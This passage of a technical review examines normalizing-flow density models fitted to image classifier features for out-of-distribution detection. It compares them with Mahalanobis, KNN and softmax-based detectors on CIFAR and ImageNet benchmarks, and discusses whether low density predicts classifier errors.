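2. Run the training images through it and store the activations of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. A ResNet18 gives 512 numbers per image and a ResNet50 gives 2,048.
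3. Fit a flow to these vectors, then put a threshold on the log-density as with pixels.

The classifier computes each class score, or logit, as a weighted sum of the features, so the features contain everything it uses to choose between classes. They also leave out much of the detail that dominates pixel densities. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that shifting an object sideways can move an image a long way in pixel space, while images of different things can be close together if their colours and brightness match. A good classifier's features should keep the shifted image close to the original and place images of different things far apart.

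The drawback of using features is that the image cannot be recovered from them. If a network trained on cats and dogs maps an airplane to the same features as a cat, any density model fitted to those features assigns both images the same density and cannot flag the airplane. A flow fitted to pixels at least has the whole image as input.

Feature densities, like pixel densities, depend on the choice of coordinates. A density threshold assumes that OOD data are spread evenly in those coordinates. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, hypothesize that some transformation always spreads them evenly, but a classifier's penultimate layer may not provide that transformation.

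### RealNVP on EfficientNet features

Kirichenko and colleagues took 1,792 features per image from an EfficientNet, a convolutional classifier, trained on ImageNet. They fitted a RealNVP with eight coupling layers to each dataset's features separately. The AUROCs are below.

| Flow trained on features of | CelebA as OOD | CIFAR-10 as OOD | SVHN as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | – | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
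| CIFAR-10 | 0.9999 | – | 0.733 |
| SVHN | 1.000 | 0.9998 | – |

Their RealNVP scored 0.060 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN when it used pixels, so even the weakest result here is a big improvement. The lower number of dimensions can't fully explain the improvement, because the features still have 1,792 values, more than half of the 3,072 in an image.

The result of 0.733 is odd, though. Kim and Yoon's similarity score reached 0.995 on the same pair, also with features from an ImageNet classifier. The two networks differ, but it looks as if RealNVP failed to use information that the features contained. Detection is also difficult in only one direction, as it is with pixels. House numbers may vary less than photographs in feature space too, in which case Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's entropy argument would apply here.

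This did not quite test the proposal to screen a classifier's inputs, because the EfficientNet was not a CIFAR-10 classifier and had been trained on over a million outside images.

### A flow that starts as a Gaussian

A simpler density model for features is a Gaussian for each class. Lee and colleagues used this in 2018 for the Mahalanobis detector, whose score for one layer of the network is

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

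where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix that all the classes share. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, this is the log-density of the features under the most likely class.

Zisselman and Tamar (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, showed that fitting a linear flow by maximum likelihood gives the same distribution as fitting a Gaussian directly. A linear flow generates data as $Az + b$ from Gaussian noise $z$, and its likelihood is highest when $b$ is the mean of the data and $AA^\top$ is their covariance matrix.

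They then added ten non-linear coupling blocks and initialized the last layer of each inner network to zero, so that the blocks change nothing at first and the flow equals the fitted Gaussian. Training adjusts only the blocks. They called the model a residual flow, but it is unrelated to ResFlow.

The residual flow had an AUROC of 0.984 on features from the first layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with small ImageNet photographs as the OOD inputs. The Gaussian and an ordinary flow both had 0.970. The ordinary flow also improved erratically during training, which made it hard to know when to stop.

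The full detector has a separate flow for every class at each of several layers, so CIFAR-100 requires hundreds of flows. A logistic regression then weights the layers. Before scoring an image, the detector can also adjust the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the feature density, as the Mahalanobis detector does.

How the Mahalanobis detector and the residual flow compare depends on the images used to tune them. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with scene photographs from the LSUN dataset as OOD, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.982 and the residual flow 0.990 when both were tuned on real OOD images. When tuned only on CIFAR-100 images and versions of them altered to fool the classifier, they scored 0.662 and 0.872.

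In the second setting, which is closer to real use, the residual flow without nudging beat the Mahalanobis detector with nudging on 17 of 18 combinations of network and datasets, though often by less than two points. Some of the gain could come from fitting each class separately, since the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussians all share one covariance matrix.

### Glow on ResNet50 and Swin-T features

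In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) used a simpler design, with one flow on the penultimate layer and no labels or nudging. The flow was a ten-block Glow with fully connected layers, trained for one pass through the data. For ImageNet, they tested the published classifiers ResNet50 and the Transformer Swin-T.

The OOD datasets were Textures (close-ups of surfaces), iNaturalist (plants and animals), and SUN and Places (both scenes). The last three contained no ImageNet classes. Cook and colleagues compared the flow with several detectors that need no density model:

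- **Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is the classifier's own confidence.
- **Energy** is $\ln \sum_k e^{y_k}$, where $y_k$ are the logits.
- **ReAct** cuts off unusually large activations before computing the energy.

| Classifier | Detector | Textures | iNaturalist | SUN | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Glow on features | 0.982 | 0.818 | 0.786 | 0.725 |
| ResNet50 | ReAct | 0.904 | 0.964 | 0.944 | 0.919 |
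| ResNet50 | Energy | 0.868 | 0.906 | 0.866 | 0.840 |
| ResNet50 | MSP | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.816 | 0.805 |
| Swin-T | Glow on features | 0.929 | 0.922 | 0.820 | 0.770 |
| Swin-T | ReAct | 0.855 | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.793 |
| Swin-T | MSP | 0.817 | 0.899 | 0.813 | 0.803 |

With ResNet50, the flow was far better than the other methods on Textures but worse than plain softmax confidence on the other three datasets. With Swin-T, it was best on three of the four datasets, mostly by small margins.

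Cook and colleagues conclude that their method beats all existing ones on far OOD data. For ImageNet, they count only Textures as far. OpenOOD, a public benchmark with fixed datasets and trained networks, also counts iNaturalist as far, and there the ResNet50 flow was almost 15 points behind ReAct. They also left out the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors, the closest rivals to a feature density.

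The CIFAR-10 results are similar. On features from a ResNet18, the flow scored 0.961 against SVHN, compared with 0.886 for the best alternative. Against CIFAR-100 it scored 0.859, about the same as MSP and slightly below energy's 0.884. A Glow trained on pixels scored only 0.517 on that pair in Schirrmeister and colleagues' tests, so using features helps a lot with near OOD data, even though the flow has no advantage there over scores computed from the logits.

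### Normalising the features

Before fitting the flow, Cook and colleagues divided each feature vector $z$ by its length. If $\hat z$ is the resulting unit vector and $W$ holds the weights of the last layer, then, ignoring a constant, the logits are

$$y = W^\top z = \lVert z \rVert \, (W^\top \hat z)$$

The direction $\hat z$ of the feature vector determines which class has the largest logit, while the length $\lVert z \rVert$ affects how confident the classifier is. An unusually clear photograph of a cat can have a very long feature vector. Few training images have vectors that long, so a flow fitted to the raw features may give the photograph a low density and wrongly flag it as out-of-distribution.

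Normalisation raised the AUROC substantially for the convolutional networks. With ResNet50, it rose from 0.870 to 0.982 on Textures and from 0.498 to 0.818 on iNaturalist. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.577 to 0.859. With Swin-T, it rose on Textures and iNaturalist but fell slightly on SUN and Places, so the benefit depends on the network. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses the same normalisation in a detector for medical images, with a RealNVP-type flow on ResNet18 features.

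### How long to train the flow

Longer training made Cook and colleagues' detector worse. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.961 after the first pass through the training data and 0.844 after the thousandth. The log-densities of the training, validation and SVHN images all rose, but those of the validation and SVHN images overlapped more and more. The AUROC began to fall long before the validation loss started to rise, so the usual rule of stopping at the best validation loss would not have prevented the decline.

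Part of this could be a side effect of normalisation. Unit vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, which has no volume in the full feature space. A flow can raise the density of every unit vector by concentrating probability in a thinner shell around the sphere, and each halving of the shell's thickness adds 0.69 nats to the log-density. This might explain why SVHN's log-density rose too. It doesn't explain the growing overlap, because thinning the shell evenly raises all the log-densities by the same amount.

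Cook and colleagues trained their flows for one pass through the training data for all their reported results. This rule allows very different amounts of training, since one pass through ImageNet covers about 25 times as many images as one through CIFAR-10. The best stopping point also varied with the OOD dataset, the flow and the classifier. The method never trains on OOD data, but finding the best stopping point would require OOD images.

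Other experiments found the opposite:

- The AUROC of Zisselman and Tamar's residual flow rose steadily with training, and they stopped at the best validation likelihood.
- Ding and colleagues trained many models of the same features with random settings, and those with better likelihoods on held-out images detected OOD images better.
- In one run by Järve and colleagues, in-distribution and OOD densities were inseparable after 59 passes but had separated after 1,999.

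The first started from a Gaussian and the last two used diffusion models, so none repeats the experiment with a Glow on normalised features. But they show that long training does not harm feature densities in general.

The type of flow mattered less than the length of training. On CIFAR-10 features, RealNVP, Glow and ResFlow scored 0.921, 0.970 and 0.969 against SVHN, and 0.863, 0.859 and 0.803 against CIFAR-100. Cook and colleagues call the results relatively insensitive to architecture, but gaps of five or six points are not negligible. They did not test MAF. I expect it to behave like the others, because feature vectors have no spatial layout and so the flows don't use the convolutions that distinguish Glow from MAF on images.

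The choice of classifier matters more. Cook and colleagues fitted flows to the features of 80 published ImageNet classifiers and tested each on Textures. Classifiers with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how well their features supported detection. Detection was better when images of the same class had similar feature vectors (correlation of 0.72 with the AUROC) and worse when the features spread widely over the sphere (−0.68). Tight clusters leave more empty space where the features of unfamiliar images can fall.

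### MAF on images of radio galaxies

Andrianomena and Tang (2023), in *Radio Galaxy Zoo*, fitted a MAF to features learned by a variational autoencoder rather than a classifier. They trained the autoencoder on about 100,000 unlabelled images of radio galaxies, each 64 by 64 pixels, and used it to encode each image as 256 numbers. The MAF they fitted to these codes had 48 MADE layers.

They computed log-densities for the training collection, two smaller labelled collections and images generated by the autoencoder. The log-densities for FR-DEEP, one of the labelled collections, fell within the range for the training collection. Some galaxies in the other, MiraBest, had log-densities below that range. The four lowest included a galaxy with bent jets and one with a jet on only one side.

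Andrianomena and Tang conclude that FR-DEEP comes from the same distribution as the training images. Overlapping log-densities can't establish that, because very different images can have the same density. The outliers are more persuasive, since a search for the training images most similar to the lowest-scoring galaxy found none with the same shape. But the search used the same codes as the MAF. The images it returned all had their galaxy in the same corner as the query, so the codes evidently record position as well as shape.

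The study reports no AUROC and has no labels for which galaxies are unusual. It shows that a MAF can find plausibly unusual galaxies from learned codes, but does not measure how many the MAF misses. *Latent Sculpting for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) also fits a MAF to learned representations, but its system detects attacks rather than unfamiliar images.

### Comparisons with other detectors in 2025 and 2026

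A limited search of the literature up to December 2026 found no benchmark of MAF on image classifier features. The closest substitute is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data. It can be used as a continuous flow, which gives a log-density that is exact up to numerical error.

Järve and colleagues fitted such a model to ResNet-18 features and compared it with leading detectors from OpenOOD, using the same trained classifiers. The nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) scores an image by its distance to the closest training features. The relative Mahalanobis detector takes the Mahalanobis distance to each class and subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the classes, which makes the score similar to a likelihood ratio. ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. TempScale divides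 the logits by a constant and uses the resulting softmax confidence as its score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion log-density | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.932 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.802 | 0.829 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
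| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.750 | 0.817 | 0.787 | 0.913 |
| TempScale | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.809 | 0.787 | 0.837 | 0.908 |

The density was a few points behind the best detector on the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-200, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes, it was barely better than chance on near OOD data. A Gaussian that ignored correlations between features did better there, at 0.709 on near OOD data and 0.772 on far OOD data.

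Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes. Another possible cause is that they standardised each feature but did not scale the vectors to unit length. Cook and colleagues' flow also performed at chance on iNaturalist before they normalised the ResNet50 features.

Ding and colleagues got better results on the full ImageNet. Their AUROCs, averaged over one near OOD dataset (ImageNet-O) and three far ones, depend strongly on the classifier.

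| Classifier | Diffusion log-density | The same, given the predicted class | KNN | Mahalanobis | ViM | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (Transformer) | 0.952 | 0.964 | 0.925 | 0.960 | 0.962 | 0.949 |
| Swin (Transformer) | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.878 |
| ResNet50d (convolutional) | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.897 | 0.883 | 0.892 | 0.711 |
| BiT (convolutional) | 0.817 | 0.828 | 0.852 | 0.866 | 0.909 | 0.785 |

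With ViT, the density that uses the predicted class was the best detector, but it beat ViM by only about a tenth of a point. It was also best on the near dataset, at 0.932 against 0.928 for Mahalanobis. ViM beat it on all five other supervised classifiers in the study. Ding and colleagues think the convolutional networks' longer feature vectors may need a larger density model.

The density is more clearly useful when there are no labels. With features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, it scored 0.932 and KNN scored 0.931. KNN requires choosing the number of neighbours, which Ding and colleagues did by trying ten values. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports 0.922 for KNN with DINOv2 on the four kinds of OOD data that Cook and colleagues used for ImageNet. Cook and colleagues' flow averaged 0.828 with ResNet50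 and 0.860 with Swin-T, but much of that gap may come from the features.

Gaussian detectors have also improved. On ImageNet-200, *RankOOD* (2025) lists the plain Mahalanobis detector at 0.619 on near OOD data and 0.747 on far, well below its relative version in the table above. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) normalises the feature vectors to unit length, as Cook and colleagues did for their flow, and consistently beats KNN on ImageNet. To show whether the extra training of a flow on features is worthwhile, it should now be compared with a Gaussian fitted to the same normalised features.

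No single type of detector does best on all OOD data. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares detectors on ImageNet, where ViM averaged 0.834 on the two near datasets and 0.949 on the three far ones. GEN, which uses only the softmax probabilities, averaged 0.847 and 0.938, and KNN averaged 0.814 and 0.938. Near OOD data are harder for all three.

Even the near OOD datasets may be too easy. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces 655 OOD images from ImageNet's validation set, so they come from the same source as the in-distribution images. On NINCO, a widely used near OOD dataset, the best combination of network and detector misses 17% of the OOD images when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images. On the new set, the lowest miss rate is 65%, from Mahalanobis++.

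## Does log-density track the classifier's errors?

An AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN measures how well a score separates the two datasets. The score may still fail to identify a classifier's errors, because a classifier can get familiar images wrong and unfamiliar ones right. Testing this requires comparing each image's density with the classifier's prediction for that image. A limited search of the literature up to December 2026 found only two experiments that do this with a MAF, and neither compares pixel density with errors on ordinary test images.

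### Common images can be hard and rare ones easy

If an image belongs to a known class, the chance that the classifier is wrong about it is $1 - P(\hat y \mid x)$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $P$ is the true probability of that class given the image. The density $p(x)$ does not appear in this expression.

Density and error can even rise together. With the two Gaussian classes centred on −1 and 1, the best possible classifier predicts the class on the same side of 0 as $x$, and its chance of error is $1/(1+e^{2|x|})$. Both this error and the density increase as $x$ approaches 0.

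| $x$ | Density | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.226 | 11.9% |
| 2 | 0.123 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.2% |

The classifier is wrong on 15.9% of all inputs. Rejecting the 5% with the lowest density raises the error rate on the rest to 16.7%, because the classifier gets nearly all of the rejected inputs right.

Photographs can be both common and ambiguous. Li and colleagues note that many ImageNet images contain objects from several classes. Classifiers are much less certain about these images than about others, although the images come from the same distribution as the training data.

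Unusual images can also be easy to classify. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened CIFAR-10 test images and gave them to a ResNet-34 classifier. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. At a factor of 2, a detector that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct predictions for each error it caught.

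The argument for using density is that classifiers learn poorly where they have little data. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, split the expected loss of a classifier $f$ at $x$ into two parts:

$$R(f, x) = A(x) + \mathrm{ER}(f, x)$$

$A(x)$ is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, because the label is partly random given the image. The excess risk, $\mathrm{ER}(f, x)$, is the classifier's loss beyond that. With the usual log loss, $A(x)$ is the entropy of the true label probabilities, and the excess risk is the KL divergence from them to the predicted probabilities.

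More training data near $x$ can reduce only the excess risk, so excess risk is the part of the classifier's risk that a low density might indicate. In the example with two Gaussians, the classifier is optimal, so its excess risk is zero everywhere. Real classifiers have both excess and irreducible risk, and finding out which is larger at low density requires measurement.

### Perfect detection without fewer errors

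Suppose a classifier receives 900 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones, and gets 10% of each group wrong. Suppose also that a density model separates the groups perfectly, so its AUROC for OOD detection is 1. Rejecting all the unfamiliar images removes 10 errors and 90 correct predictions, so the error rate on the remaining 900 images is still 10%.

If the 100 images all belong to unknown classes, the classifier gets them all wrong and makes 190 errors in total. Rejecting the unfamiliar images then cuts the error rate from 19% to 10%. The table adds a case in between and assumes that density is unrelated to error within each group.

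| Error rate on unfamiliar images | Overall error rate | Error rate after rejection | Correct predictions lost | AUROC for OOD inputs | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 90 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 13% | 10% | 60 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 19% | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |

In the first row, the density detects OOD inputs perfectly but ranks correct predictions above errors only half the time, which is no better than chance. Even in the last row, it misses the 90 errors on familiar images.

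### Other measures of the relation

AUROC treats all errors alike. Researchers who want to take account of how wrong a prediction is can use Spearman's rank correlation between an uncertainty score and the loss. They rank the images by each quantity and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between image $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of images (with no ties). For example, suppose four images have log-densities of −10, −20, −30 and −40, and losses of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 2. Ranking them from highest to lowest density gives 1, 2, 3, 4, and their ranks from lowest to highest loss are 1, 3, 2, 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 0.8$. A value of 1 would mean that loss always rises as density falls, and 0 means no steady trend.

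The correlation coefficient $\rho$ can be close to 0 even when density helps predict errors. This could happen if the classifier did badly on both the densest and the least dense images but better on those in between. Plotting the error rate in ten equal bins of images, sorted by density, would show this curve.

The risk-coverage curve is the most useful plot for choosing a threshold. It shows the error rate among accepted images for every share of images accepted. For the first row of the table above, the curve is flat at 10%. An ideal error detector would reach an error rate of zero by rejecting 100 images.

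### MAF density and loss on house numbers

Lahlou and colleagues' method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), trains a second network to predict a classifier's loss. In their image experiment, this error predictor receives the log-density from a MAF, a variance from DUE, and a marker for whether the image was in the training data, but not the image itself. DUE is a method that puts a Gaussian process on top of a neural network's features.

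The error predictor has to be trained on unfamiliar images, so Lahlou and colleagues trained five sets of models, each on eight of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and used the other two classes as unfamiliar data. They then retrained the classifier, the MAF and DUE on all ten classes and tested them on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The classifier was a ResNet-18 with 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table gives rank correlations with its loss on SVHN. Where they report a comparison between methods, the correlations are averages over three training runs.

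| Uncertainty score | Rank correlation with loss |
|---|---|
| Dropout (repeated predictions with random units switched off) | 0.287 |
| MAF log-density | 0.305 |
| DUE variance | 0.378 |
| Deep ensemble (disagreement between five classifiers) | 0.381 |
| DEUP with the DUE variance and training marker | 0.401 |
| DEUP with the MAF log-density and training marker | 0.403 |
| DEUP with all three | 0.426 |

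The MAF's correlation of 0.305 is weak. If the score and the loss were related like correlated Gaussians, the image scored as more uncertain would have the higher loss in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Even the direction of the correlation is slightly unclear. Lahlou and colleagues describe 0.305 as the correlation between the error and the log-density. Taken literally, this means that images with higher log-density had higher losses. They probably reversed the sign so that low density counted as high uncertainty, but the paper doesn't say so. The combined results can't show which reading is correct because the error predictor could learn either direction.

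A house number belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes, so the classifier is wrong about all of them. Lahlou and colleagues gave the classifier a separate output between 0 and 1 for each class and set the correct answer for a house number to zero on every output. The loss is then

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{10} \ln\left(1 - f_i(x)\right)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the output for class $i$. If one output is 0.5 and the rest are near zero, the loss is about 0.7. If that output is 0.99, the loss is about 4.6. The coefficient therefore measures whether density can pick out the house numbers about which the classifier is most confidently wrong. It doesn't measure whether density separates correct from incorrect predictions.

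This also rules out a fair comparison with the classifier's own confidence. The loss on an image of a house number rises with confidence almost by definition, so low confidence would look like a very unreliable warning sign on these images, even if it worked well on ordinary ones.

When DEUP's error predictor receives only the MAF density and the training marker, its predicted loss for house numbers can depend only on the density, because the marker is the same for all of them. A strictly monotonic function of the density would have the same rank correlation, except possibly for its sign, yet the correlation rose from 0.305 to 0.403. Unless the two figures come from different MAFs, or ties between predictions affected the result, the error predictor learned a non-monotonic relation, which a single threshold on the density would miss.

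Lahlou and colleagues also tested DEUP on CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions such as blur and noise to CIFAR-10's test images. For every type of corruption, DEUP's predictions tracked the classifier's error better than the other methods' predictions did. They tested only the full method there, so the MAF's contribution is unknown.

### MAF features and ordinary test errors

Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) ran the other MAF test in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*. They trained two classifiers on CIFAR-100, a DenseNet with 72.8% accuracy and a Wide ResNet with 80.2%, and fitted several density models to the classifiers' features. They then checked whether low density identified the images in CIFAR-100's own test set that the classifiers got wrong.

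The best density model was a mixture of Gaussians, which beat both a variational autoencoder and a five-layer MAF with 128 hidden units per layer. The mixture did about as well as calibrated softmax confidence on the Wide ResNet, but worse on the DenseNet. The MAF was therefore worse than softmax confidence on the DenseNet, and probably on the Wide ResNet too. Shao and colleagues show the comparison as curves, without giving an AUROC for the MAF in the text.

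They were surprised that the simpler model won, and they did not explain why it did. One possible reason is that a classifier tends to pack each class into its own cluster, which suits a mixture of Gaussians. A MAF has to bend one Gaussian continuously into all the clusters, so it leaves thin bridges of density between them, where the classifier is likely to make errors. Long training may also have hurt the MAF, which ran for 1,000 passes through the data. Cook and colleagues found that long training harmed their Glow model.

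Shao and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on the images themselves, which is the closest available test of an autoregressive pixel density. They found its densities for correctly and incorrectly classified images "almost indistinguishable", although a statistical test gave a p-value of about 0.00009. Even a tiny difference can be significant in a large sample. If they used all 10,000 test images, that p-value corresponds to an AUROC only about 0.03 from chance. For the Gaussian mixture on features, the p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-13}$, which corresponds to an AUROC about 0.05 from chance with the same number of images, or further from chance with fewer.

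Shao and colleagues also tried to correct errors by changing the features. They moved each image's feature vector a short way towards higher density under the Gaussian mixture and classified it again. At best, this raised the DenseNet's test accuracy from 72.7% to 73.4%, and it made almost no difference to the Wide ResNet. Low feature density may accompany errors, but raising the density didn't correct many of them, and it made some correct predictions wrong.

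### Length, direction and correctness

Cook and colleagues' flow on classifier features detected OOD images much better after they scaled the feature vectors to unit length. They also plotted the log-density of CIFAR-10 features under a Glow model and marked which images a ResNet18 had classified correctly. Images with higher log-density were more likely to be classified correctly when the features had unit length, but they saw no such relation with unscaled features. They do not give a coefficient for the relation or an AUROC for detecting errors.

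The densities of the scaled features also rose with the original length of the feature vector, although the flow never received that length. Longer vectors go with higher confidence, so the density could duplicate information that the softmax already provides. Showing that it adds information would require comparing images with equal confidence and checking whether the classifier makes more errors on those with lower density, which Cook and colleagues did not do.

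### Gradual shift

Cameras often degrade gradually, through dirt, fog or a failing sensor. *Density-Softmax* uses a feature density to lower a classifier's confidence as this happens. Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, fit a normalising flow to the classifier's features, rescale the density to lie between 0 and 1, and multiply the logits by it:

$$P(y = i \mid x) = \frac{e^{p(z)\,g_i(z)}}{\sum_j e^{p(z)\,g_j(z)}}$$

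Here $z$ is the feature vector, $g_i(z)$ is the logit for class $i$, and $p(z)$ is the rescaled density. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the top probability is 94% when the density is 1 and 54% when it is 0.25. At a density of zero, all classes are equally probable.

Bui and Liu's histograms show the flow's densities falling as the corruption in CIFAR-10-C becomes more severe. Classifiers also make more errors on more severely corrupted images, so density and accuracy fall together across severity levels. Among images at the same level, however, density might be unrelated to errors. It could then help detect a failing camera, but not help choose which of its images to reject. Bui and Liu do not report a correlation between density and errors for individual images.

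The paper's main measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting predictions into bins by confidence. The table compares the paper's method with plain softmax for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, Density-Softmax | ECE, softmax | ECE, Density-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 0.023 | 0.010 |
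| CIFAR-10.1 (a natural shift) | 89.9% | 91.6% | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted) | 76.1% | 79.2% | 0.153 | 0.060 |

The density can't be directly responsible for the higher accuracy, because it multiplies every logit by the same positive number, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. Bui and Liu also trained the network to be less sensitive to small changes in the image. Without that constraint, accuracy on severely blurred images fell from 91.2% to 78.6%. Without the density, ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.01 to 0.03, so the density seems to improve calibration.

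A classifier's confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing errors from correct predictions. A classifier with 76% accuracy that assigned 76% confidence to every image would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting errors. Lowering all of an overconfident classifier's confidences by a suitable amount also improves its calibration. Temperature scaling, which the TempScale detector also uses, can do this without a density model, but Bui and Liu's main results do not include it.

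Other density-based methods have had less success. *Natural Posterior Network* (2021) also uses one normalising flow to estimate a classifier's uncertainty. In Bui and Liu's tests, its expected calibration error was lower than plain softmax's on CIFAR-10-C (0.121), but slightly higher on corrupted CIFAR-100 images (0.265 against 0.239).

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* compares methods that estimate uncertainty without averaging over many networks, including feature-density methods. It reports that many of them are poorly calibrated under both synthetic and realistic gradual shifts. Some of their techniques for shaping features were also only weakly related to calibration and OOD detection. Bui and Liu's good results therefore may not hold for other feature densities.

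### Density against softmax confidence

The baseline for any density model is maximum softmax probability, which requires no extra computation. For images of known classes, a well-trained softmax estimates $P(\hat y \mid x)$, which determines the chance of error, so density can help predict errors only where that estimate is unreliable.

The results of Shao and colleagues fit this division. Softmax confidence found ordinary test errors at least as well as any of their density models, but their Gaussian mixture was better at detecting images from outside CIFAR-100. With the DenseNet, it detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.806 for calibrated softmax. It also detected many adversarial images, which are altered almost invisibly to make the classifier fail. Softmax confidence did not detect these reliably because the classifier is confident when it misclassifies them.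 A user who expects all of these problems might combine softmax confidence with the density score.

In *Concurrent Misclassification and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, Gudovskiy, Okuno and Nakata (2023) tried to detect both ordinary errors and unknown objects with one model. Their classifiers label every pixel of a street scene. For each pixel, a small coupling flow takes two numbers computed from the energy score and estimates whether the classifier's prediction is correct.

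The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, treating rejected pixels as an extra class. Missed errors and needless rejections both lower the score, so higher is better. These are the results for the SegFormer classifier.

| Detector | Clean images | Corrupted images | Snow only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 62.2% | 35.8% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 63.6% | 52.2% | 32.8% |
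| Flow on energy scores | 81.4% | 70.1% | 51.5% |

Softmax confidence did worse than having no detector, presumably because it rejected too many correct pixels at the chosen threshold. The flow gained most on snowy images. But Gudovskiy and colleagues trained the flow on pixels marked as correct or incorrect, using a loss equivalent to an ordinary classifier's, whereas softmax confidence had no such training. The comparison shows that learning from known errors helps, but gives little information about an unsupervised density such as a MAF's.

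### Should a detector look for errors or unfamiliar images?

Guérin and colleagues argue that OOD detection is the wrong goal for a safety monitor. They call the set of inputs that a classifier gets right its model scope, and say that a monitor should reject anything outside it. Researchers can check whether a test image is in scope by comparing the classifier's prediction with the true label, but whether an image is OOD is often a matter of opinion, as with the brightened photographs.

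Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector to see how much a better one could achieve. They used two network architectures and 27 pairings of a familiar dataset with unknown classes, altered images or adversarial attacks. On images from unknown classes, the perfect detector's median recall of the classifier's errors was below 0.93. It did worse on altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

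That recall would probably be much lower in use, because it depends on what proportion of the images are unfamiliar. A classifier with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If 10,000 images from unknown classes arrive as well, a perfect OOD detector misses 630 of 10,630 errors, or 6%. If only 100 arrive, it misses 630 of 730, or 86%.

Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors and found that they ranked differently on detecting OOD inputs than on detecting the classifier's errors. A detector chosen for its OOD results may therefore be the wrong one for catching errors.

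One suggestion is to leave misclassified training images out when fitting a monitor. For a monitor that draws boxes around the training features, this raised the average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77, with precision steady at about 0.68. It would probably help a MAF less, because one extreme image can stretch a box a long way but has little effect on a fitted density. The ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, about a quarter of a percent, which is also too few to change the density much.

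Li and colleagues also think the field has gone wrong, but for a different reason. They accept that one may want to know whether an image comes from another distribution, but argue that confidence and feature distance measure other things. For example, confidence scores often flag ImageNet images that contain several objects. The AUROC for separating these from images of unknown classes was only about 0.6. Flagging such an image is a false alarm in OOD detection, but it may be correct in error detection, because the classifier could easily choose the wrong object.

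They make a similar objection to density. In their example, familiar data come from $N(0,1)$ and OOD data from $N(2,1)$, and the model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean. The perfect model has a mean of 0 and an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the mean far to the left ruins the fit but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the model's density then falls as $x$ increases.

When inputs shift only mildly, Li and colleagues would often prefer a classifier that still labels them correctly to a detector that flags them. The two aims can conflict. Training a ResNet-18 to be uncertain about a set of outside images improved its detection of most unknown classes but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 percentage points.

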